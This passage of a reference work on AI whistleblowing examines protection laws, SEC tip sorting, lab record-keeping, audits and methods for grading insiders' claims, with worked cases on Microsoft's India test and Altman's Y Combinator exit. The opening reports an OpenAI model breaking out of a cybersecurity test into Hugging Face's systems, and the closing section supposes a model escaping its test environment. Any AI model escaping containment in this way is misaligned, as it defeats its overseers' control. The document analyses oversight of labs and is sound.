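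The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, as well as reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current law with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, because the employee might have had no violation to report.

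According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bill covers independent contractors as well as employees, and a person who suffers retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor. Sayidali and colleagues instead say that a later version added contractors, which Grassley and Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so an employee should check its final text before relying on either account.

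A rival proposal is narrower. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that this draft protects employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or regulations on AI. The draft would not protect an employee who reported a lawful but dangerous decision, even with good evidence.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Anonymous reports | What the recipient must do |
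|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who handle critical safety risks; other employees for violations only | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law | Yes, through a large lab's internal channel | Lab: monthly updates. Attorney General: refer calls, publish annual figures |
| EU Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, board members and others | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | The AI Office accepts them; member states decide for their own authorities | National authorities: acknowledge, follow up, give feedback |
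| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger | No special channel | No set procedure |
| Federal bill (pending in August 2026) | Employees; contractors too, by one summary | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger | No special channel | Labor Department: handle complaints of retaliation |

### How the SEC sorts tips

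The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has far more experience with insiders' reports than any AI regulator. In its annual report for the 2024 fiscal year, it counted about 25,000 whistleblower tips, but two people had sent more than 14,000 of them. The raw number of tips would therefore have been a poor guide to the state of the industry.

SEC staff enter tips into a single database, where a specialist office in the enforcement division reviews them. The office can send a tip to investigators, attach it to an open case, refer it to another agency or take no further action. A tip is more likely to go forward if it is specific, recent and credible. Unlike a general claim that "the company misleads investors", a tip that identifies a false invoice and names the person who approved it gives staff a document to demand and a witness to question.

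Whistleblowers who want a reward from the SEC must declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip, but the lawyer must verify their identity and keep the signed form. This gives the SEC some assurance that the tip comes from a real person, much as an independent verifier of newspaper sources would give readers.

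If a tip to the SEC leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people in 2024. Comparing the number of awards with the number of tips would not show what share of tips were true, because most awards are for tips from earlier years and an accurate report of a small fraud earns nothing.

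An AI regulator could copy this sorting process more easily than it could match the results. The SEC enforces detailed rules about what companies must tell investors and can subpoena the records that would show a breach. If an insider tells California's Attorney General that nine days of testing was reckless, the state may have no rule to check the claim against and few staff who can judge the tests.

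### Records that make later checking possible

A lab could make its decisions much easier to check by keeping a one-page log entry for each major release. The entry would list the date, who made the decision, the planned and actual number of testing days, what the tests found, and who objected. The imaginary lab's entry would immediately settle the claim about nine days. A few years of entries would also show how often managers overrode the safety team. The log would be less useful for establishing the chief executive's motive.

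People who know that a judge may read the log will write it carefully, and may move the real argument to a phone call. Objectors should therefore write their own entries, and the system should keep every earlier version. The lab should preserve messages sent around the time of the decision, including any on apps that normally delete them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It does not require these records, but a log would let an investigator check whether developers did what they had published.

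*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that each lab set up a board to oversee internal deployment and write detailed safety documentation before using an advanced model internally. It also proposes sharing that documentation with selected staff and government agencies. A copy outside the company would be particularly valuable as evidence because the lab couldn't quietly revise it later.

### Investigations that end in a written report

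After a dispute, a company can hire outside lawyers to investigate. In 2014 General Motors published an inquiry led by the lawyer Anton Valukas into why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. His 325-page report drew on more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents. Some employees told him they had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

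The company's chief executive, Mary Barra, called the report "brutally tough". Senator Richard Blumenthal called it "the best report money can buy", because the company had paid for it and it largely cleared senior management. His objection is reasonable, but he could make it in detail only because he had the text. Readers of OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review can't examine the review's reasoning like this.

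A useful report gives the evidence for each finding, marks which claims are second-hand, and describes the conflicts the investigators couldn't resolve. The company should let directors who had no part in the dispute choose the investigators and set their questions. It can withhold names and technical details from the published version, as long as it says what kind of material is missing.

### Outside auditors and staff interviews

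Auditors can interview staff before anything has gone wrong. If managers pick the interviewees, the auditors may hear only from contented employees, and if the auditors wait for volunteers, they may hear mostly from angry ones. They would do better to draw names at random from the full staff list and add the people closest to the decision. An accusation from a randomly chosen employee is much stronger evidence than the same accusation from someone who came forward unprompted, as in the earlier example of a lab with 500 staff.

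No manager or company lawyer should sit in on the interviews, and the auditors should publish how many people they approached and how many declined. OpenAI limits which employees Apollo Research can talk to without involving the company, which makes it hard to interview a sample of employees this way and lets the company know who has been talking.

Auditors also have reason to be cautious, because a lab can end their contract or their access. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators as well as protection for whistleblowers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis,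 but the enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes a bill under which a Commerce Department official would license and oversee outside verifiers. A government licence could make auditors less dependent on a lab's goodwill, though much would depend on who paid them.

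### What companies fear

Labs worry that reports and audits will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. This concern is strongest when an insider goes to the press, since nobody can take back a published training method, and weaker when the insider reports confidentially to an official. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before sharing the reports. When a lab redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator with the power to demand that version could check whether the lab had removed a real secret or only something embarrassing.

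Since 2016, federal law has also given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026, first published in 2019) argues that companies' property rights in their algorithms keep outsiders from finding discrimination, and that whistleblower protection can help counter this. But the immunity covers only reports of suspected violations, so it would not clearly help an employee who revealed a dangerous but lawful decision.

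Lawyers raise a different objection to written reports. A company that publishes the findings of an internal investigation may lose some of its attorney-client privilege and give its opponents a guide to suing it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers in such an investigation, but not the underlying facts. If the risk is too great, a company may decide not to investigate at all. One solution is to commission a factual report for publication and keep the legal advice in a separate document. Investigators should then warn employees before each interview that the company may release what they say, even though some will be less frank as a result.

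False accusations are also a danger, especially for a company with many employees. The EU Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports and protects the identity of the people accused. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that covered employees need only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, so someone who reports a sincere but weakly supported worry could lose anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished them.

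An internal channel should catch worries while they are still early and uncertain, because the logs still exist and the people involved still remember the meeting. The lab can check such a worry without assuming that it is true or punishing the person who raised it. Companies might say they need some defence against careless charges, and this check can provide one. If the claim is that testing took nine days, a manager who allowed the full eight weeks can show the investigator the schedule.

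## What standards should an account meet before it is used?

A manager with the test schedule can settle the claim about nine days, but most people who hear an insider's claim must decide what to do without such a record. Intelligence officers, political scientists and UN investigators have each developed methods for rating such claims. None was designed for AI labs, but parts of all three are useful.

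### Separate grades for source and information

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a code for grading raw intelligence that NATO still uses. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, so "B2" means probably true information from a usually reliable source.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
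|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

Officers should rate the source with a letter and the information with a number. They should choose the two independently, because a source's reputation doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. The letter depends mainly on how good the source's past reports were, and the number depends on how well the information fits what other sources have reported.

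This suits an informant who reports every month better than a lab employee who contacts a reporter once. The employee has no past record, so she gets an F, and if her information is entirely new, it gets a 6. Many important disclosures would therefore start as F6, which doesn't help the reader decide whether to believe them. An older version of the NATO standard also gave a 5 to information that contradicted earlier reports. An officer applying that version in June 2024 could have marked down Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, because the claim seemed to conflict with what Microsoft had told Semafor the year before.

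Officers also find it hard to judge the two grades separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that officers mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In 1975 Samet tested whether US army captains read the codes consistently. The captains first chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on two reports with different codes, such as A3 and C1. They then gave a probability for each code. In a third of cases, these probabilities contradicted their earlier choice or failed to support it.

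In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated codes without seeing the reports behind them. They gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight when asked how accurate the information was likely to be, but gave the letter more weight when asked how trustworthy the information was, although that question was not about the source. A group of 175 members of the public, most of whom had never seen the code, answered similarly. Readers who admire a whistleblower may also give a claim more credit than the evidence supports.

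*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that such methods hide officers' subjective judgement instead of guiding it, and recommends flexible guidelines that consider context. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) offers a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories. One such scheme combines three types of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three types of content (true, indeterminate or false). Its categories are clearer than "fairly reliable", but a reporter seldom knows whether a source is honest.

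The Admiralty system is most useful because it rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of the information, two things people easily confuse. Few lab insiders have a track record to judge, however, so evaluators should assess the source by how the person knows the particular thing they claim.

### Tests from political science

Political scientists use process tracing to work out how and why a single event happened, by looking for evidence that would help them choose between explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests of a claim, which differ in whether failing rules the claim out and whether passing confirms it. The table applies them to the claim that the imaginary lab cut testing from eight weeks to nine days.

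| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A rival had just announced a launch | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker |
| Hoop | An earlier plan allowed eight weeks | The claim survives | The claim is wrong |
| Smoking gun | A manager's message stopping the tests on day nine, nearly seven weeks early | The claim is right | The claim is somewhat weaker, since the manager could have phoned |
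| Doubly decisive | Complete plans and access logs that show the cut | The claim is right and its rivals are wrong | The claim is wrong |

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same evidence can serve as a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. At an AI lab, the type of test depends largely on whether the records are complete. If the lab deletes its messages after 30 days, failing to find an eight-week plan no longer refutes the claim, so the search is a straw-in-the-wind test rather than a hoop test.

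Bennett (2014) points out in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian reasoning. In terms of likelihood ratios, a hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true, while a smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would almost never exist if the claim were false. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends later work by Humphreys and Jacobs that treats these tests as matters of degree.

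The addendum also cites Zaks, who showed that competing explanations don't always exclude each other. So an email in which the chief executive says she trusts the early test results would not refute the employee's claim that she wanted to beat a rival.

Collier advises researchers to describe the situation accurately at several moments before looking for causes. A reporter investigating the nine-day test should therefore first establish what the plan was in January, what it was in March and when the testers stopped. Insiders often start with the explanation, and a reporter who does the same may spend weeks trying to explain a cut that never happened.

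### What UN investigators require

UN commissions of inquiry often investigate governments that won't let them in, so they too must reach conclusions without seeing the other side's records. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, explains in its guidance that most of these commissions ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something happened. Fewer use the stricter "balance of probabilities", which requires that it more likely happened than not. The commissions don't try to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

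The 2013 commission on North Korea made a finding when it had reliable information, consistent with other material, that would persuade "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person". The 2011 commission on Libya used the balance of probabilities. A 2010 mission that investigated Israel's attack on an aid flotilla did too, but its members also wanted to feel "sure of their conclusions", which sounds more demanding. Since the name of a standard can be misleading, OHCHR tells commissions to explain in their reports what their standard means.

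Investigators should try to support each piece of information with two other reliable, independent sources. One other source may be enough if the first is a reliable primary source, and that other source can be the investigator's own observation. For example, if a man says that soldiers tortured him, the investigator's observation of scars consistent with his story can count as corroboration.

When a crime has only one witness, OHCHR allows investigators to check whether the details of the account fit what people generally know about the incident and whether similar incidents form a pattern. This is riskier at AI labs. Once newspapers have reported that a chief executive misleads colleagues, anyone can tell a new story that fits the pattern, and an honest person may mistake an innocent misunderstanding for deception. The pattern is useful corroboration only if the new witness hadn't heard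 about it.

OHCHR also separates the questions of whether an event happened, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible, which articles about AI labs often combine. There may be good evidence that an event happened but almost none about who was responsible.

### A proposed procedure for insider claims

The procedure, grades and thresholds below are this reference's own proposal. They combine the Admiralty system's separate questions, the search for evidence that could refute a claim, and the UN practice of explaining the standard of proof. Nobody has tested them on a large set of claims.

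1. Split the account into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. For each claim, record how the source knows, how long after the event they first described it, and which records exist or ought to exist.
3. Record what the source stands to gain or lose. Do the same for anyone who denies the claim.
4. Ask each supporting source where they learned it, and count everyone who relies on the same person or document as one source.
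5. Put the exact claim to the person or company it concerns, and allow time to check. Record who replied and how they know.
6. Write down what evidence would show that the claim is wrong, then look for it.
7. Have three people grade the claim separately before they compare reasons.
8. Publish the grade with its date and the reasons for it.

Step 6 excludes some claims from grading. If a source says that a lab's leaders "don't really care about safety" and no decision by those leaders could count against the claim, a writer can quote it as an opinion but shouldn't grade it.

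Step 7 uses three graders because of research on how well intelligence reports meet professional standards. Individual raters in that research disagreed a good deal, even after training, but the combined ratings of small groups were much more reliable. If the three graders still disagree after comparing reasons, they should publish the disagreement.

Publishing full reasons in step 8 can expose a confidential source, as OHCHR warns. The graders might have to write "a person with direct access to the records" without saying which records. If so, they should state that they have withheld something.

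| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Established | A record from the time shows it directly, or the party it damages has admitted it |
| Probable | A first-hand account and at least one independent source or record agree |
| Plausible | One first-hand account from someone whose access the grader has confirmed |
| Lead | A second-hand account, an inference, or a source whose access is unknown |
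| Contradicted | Better evidence shows that the claim is wrong |

Graders should add the label "disputed" to a claim if someone in a position to know denies it. A colleague's opinion about an executive's motive is an inference, so it starts as a lead however well the colleague knows the executive. Graders can raise its grade if the executive wrote down that motive at the time.

A low grade means that the evidence is weak, not that the claim is probably false.

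### How much evidence each use needs

The strength of evidence needed depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let F be the harm from acting on a false claim and M the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the claim is true exceeds F / (F + M).

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to ask the imaginary lab for its test schedule. An unnecessary request would waste a few hours, and the regulator thinks missing a dangerous shortcut would be 20 times as bad. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the regulator is instead considering a large fine, and thinks punishing an innocent lab is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the threshold is 90 percent. People will disagree about how bad these mistakes are, but few would put the two thresholds close together.

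| Use | Lowest grade | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry or requesting records | Lead | The claim is specific enough to check |
| Publishing an allegation | Plausible | The article names or describes the source and includes the reply |
| Publishing a finding as fact | Probable | Established, if it accuses a named person of wrongdoing |
| Shaping a general rule | Several plausible claims | The rule would still make sense if any one of them were false |
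| Penalising a company | Established | The company has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer |
| Penalising a person | Established | The evidence covers what that person did and knew |

Courts and regulators must apply the legal standard, which in civil cases is often the balance of probabilities. The last two rows are for people with more discretion, such as directors deciding whether to dismiss an executive for misconduct.

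A general rule needs less evidence about any one event because it accuses nobody. On 5 June 2024, the day after Kokotajlo's complaint appeared, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, repeated a recommendation that Microsoft and OpenAI test products more cautiously in the lab before releasing them to the public. That advice would have been reasonable even if Microsoft's denial about India had been true. A rule requiring joint safety boards to approve every foreign trial would have depended much more on the claim about India.

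### Grading the India test

The claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India "without board approval" can mislead people who don't know that "board" means the Deployment Safety Board Microsoft ran with OpenAI, not OpenAI's directors. The account contains two main claims, and later reports have added two more.

| Claim | Grade in early June 2024 | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing used an early version of GPT-4 in India | Lead, disputed | Established |
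| It did so before the safety board had approved | Lead, disputed | Established |
| The test broke the safety board's rules | Lead, disputed | Lead |
| Altman knew of the test when he met OpenAI's directors | Not yet part of the account | Lead, disputed |

*How the source knows.* Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI but had only heard about the test.

*Delay.* He made the claim publicly about a year and a half after the test.

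*Records.* A user in India posted chatbot replies in November 2022, but Fortune could not confirm that they were authentic. Even if authentic, they would be weak evidence because they don't identify the model that produced them. Microsoft's server logs would identify it.

Kokotajlo and Microsoft both had interests at stake. Kokotajlo was campaigning for stronger protection for insiders and had given up a great deal to be able to criticise OpenAI. Microsoft had a reputation to protect and a commercial interest in the new Bing.

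*Independence.* Nobody had published another independent account when Kokotajlo spoke. Microsoft's later admission was independent of his account because the company ran the test and had its own records.

*Reply.* Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later admitted it.

*What would refute it.* Logs showing only older models in India, or a dated approval from before the test, would do so.

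In early June 2024, the evidence was a second-hand account of the test and a specific denial from Shaw. That was enough to justify asking Microsoft for its logs, but not enough to state as fact that the test had happened. Shaw's denial needed the same scrutiny. A reporter could have asked him who had checked the logs and for which months.

Microsoft's admission, as Warren and Trahan described it, covered both the model and the missing approval, so both claims are established. The safety board's minutes would still be useful, because they could show whether anyone had asked for approval and what the answer was.

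To decide the separate question of whether the test broke a rule, an investigator would need the rule as it stood in 2022. Microsoft has written that it and OpenAI set capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". The wording could have been different then, and a trial on some users in India may or may not have counted as a release.

The claim that Altman concealed the test from the directors has the weakest support, because Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know of the test at the time. Windows Central also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, so nobody should publish the claim as fact. Madhyamam quotes the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton as saying that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which a writer should present as his assessment of how people responded.

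### Grading the Y Combinator claim

In his memo to OpenAI's directors, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for behaviour similar to his behaviour at OpenAI. This statement combines an event, the reason for it and a comparison of Altman's behaviour at two companies.

| Claim | Grade in November 2023 | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator's founders prompted Altman's departure | Lead | Probable |
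| His behaviour was the reason | Lead | Lead, disputed |
| It was the same kind of behaviour as at OpenAI | Lead | Lead, disputed |

*How the source knows.* Sutskever heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap.

*Delay.* About four years passed between Altman's departure and the memo.

*Records.* The memo cited none. Y Combinator's founders and partners probably exchanged messages about the departure when it happened.

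*Interests.* Sutskever wanted the directors to remove Altman. Paul Graham, who has since contradicted the claim, is an old ally of Altman's.

*Independence.* The Washington Post's unnamed sources also said that Graham had forced Altman out, but readers can't tell whether any of them heard the story from the same people Lightcap did.

An account should be presented with any replies that dispute it. Graham says Y Combinator did not fire Altman, and that its founders told him to find a successor if he meant to work at OpenAI full-time. Altman has disputed testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

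It should be clear what evidence would refute an account. The claim that the founders wanted a successor because of Altman's behaviour has to pass a hoop test, meaning a test that rules the claim out if it fails. It fails if they would have been content for him to stay once he gave up his job at OpenAI. A dated message making that offer would refute the claim, and a message from the same weeks saying that he had to go because of his conduct would confirm it.

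Graham's account supports the first claim, because he took part in the conversation and agrees that the founders raised the subject. The newspaper's sources also agree, though we don't know what access they had. This evidence is strong enough to say "prompted" but not "fired".

Farrow and Marantz have since reported in The New Yorker that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners were frustrated enough with Altman's behaviour to complain to Graham. They wrote that Graham and Jessica Livingston, his wife and fellow founder, apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. If the partners did complain, the memo's story was not entirely invented, and its second claim is more likely. But Altman could still have left for another reason, and Graham gives one. Without evidence connecting the complaints to his departure, the claim is still a lead to investigate.

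The third claim requires details of Altman's conduct at both companies. The accusations in the memo were that he created chaos, started too many projects and set people against each other. The complaints at Y Combinator may have been about some of these things or about something else, such as how much time he spent on OpenAI.

When the directors read the memo in 2023, all three claims were leads. That was enough to justify calling Lightcap and Graham, which would have taken very little effort, but not to count the departure as earlier misconduct when deciding whether to dismiss Altman. The directors had other evidence, including messages Murati had supplied, so grading these claims as leads doesn't determine whether their decision was right.

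### Companies that control the records

A critic could object that these standards reward secrecy. A lab holds the schedules, logs and minutes that could establish a claim, so it can keep the claim's grade low by refusing to release them. Accounts from employees who copied documents would also be graded higher than those from equally truthful colleagues who obeyed the rules.

The threshold for opening an inquiry is low, so an insider can give a regulator a lead without documents, and a regulator with legal powers can then demand them. UN commissions can also choose a standard of proof that takes account of the information they can access. Lowering the standard for a published finding is harder to defend, because a lab may be withholding documents to protect a trade secret, and the accusation may be false.

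Graders can also treat a lab's refusal to release a record as evidence, though it is usually weak. Suppose an innocent lab would release its schedule 60 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (90 percent divided by 40 percent) and would raise a 20 percent belief in guilt to 36 percent. If lawyers make every company refuse everything, the ratio is 1 and a refusal is not evidence either way. In their published reasons, graders should always state which record would settle the matter and that the lab declined to provide it, so that readers know why the grade is low.

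The same standards should apply to companies' public statements, so a spokesperson's unsupported assurance that the lab tested a model thoroughly is also a lead.

These measures reduce the companies' advantage but don't remove it. Some true claims will never get beyond "plausible" because a lab deleted the record or never made one. Only rules that require labs to keep records can do much about that.

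### Grades that look more exact than they are

Research on the Admiralty system gives good reason to doubt any grading scale. The captains in Samet's study had official definitions and still interpreted the codes inconsistently, and three graders using "plausible" and "probable" will sometimes do the same. The proposed grades depend on what kind of evidence exists, which is easier to agree on than how reliable a person seems, but graders still have to decide whether two sources are independent and whether a record shows something "directly".

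The reasons for a grade matter more than the grade itself. A reader who knows that a claim is "probable because a tester described the schedule and a calendar entry matches" can disagree about the calendar entry. But other writers may repeat the grade and drop the reasons, just as retellings of the Axios story about unreleased models changed how many employees it described. A publisher can limit this by putting the main reason in the same sentence as the grade.

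A regulator with thousands of tips has to sort them somehow, and grades are easier to challenge than unwritten judgements, which would be just as subjective. Some people would prefer a careful description of the evidence with no grades, and that would be better for a historian with a few claims to discuss.

### When there is no time to check

Suppose an employee tells a regulator that a model has broken out of its test environment and is sending instructions to outside servers. Finding three graders and two independent sources could take days, and the damage might be done by then.

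The regulator can still ask the employee, "How do you know?" and "What can I look at now?" If the employee is watching the network traffic, the regulator can ask the lab's security team to look at the same traffic. The lab can disconnect the system and copy the logs before anyone knows for certain what happened. A lead is enough to justify these steps, because a missed escape could do far more harm than losing a few hours of work to a false alarm.

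Emergency measures should be reversible and end on a set date unless someone finds better evidence. They also shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for using an account for other purposes. For example, a danger on the network may justify disconnecting a model immediately, but it isn't a reason to rush to name the engineer responsible.

An order to postpone a launch is a harder case. A delay can drive away a lab's customers and help its competitors, so a rival or an angry employee has a reason to invent an emergency just before a release. A regulator may underestimate how much a false alarm harms the company. It could limit the delay to 48 hours and demand the test results during that time, but it will still stop some safe launches because of false tips, and allow some dangerous ones because the only employee who knew about the problem couldn't explain it convincingly on the phone.
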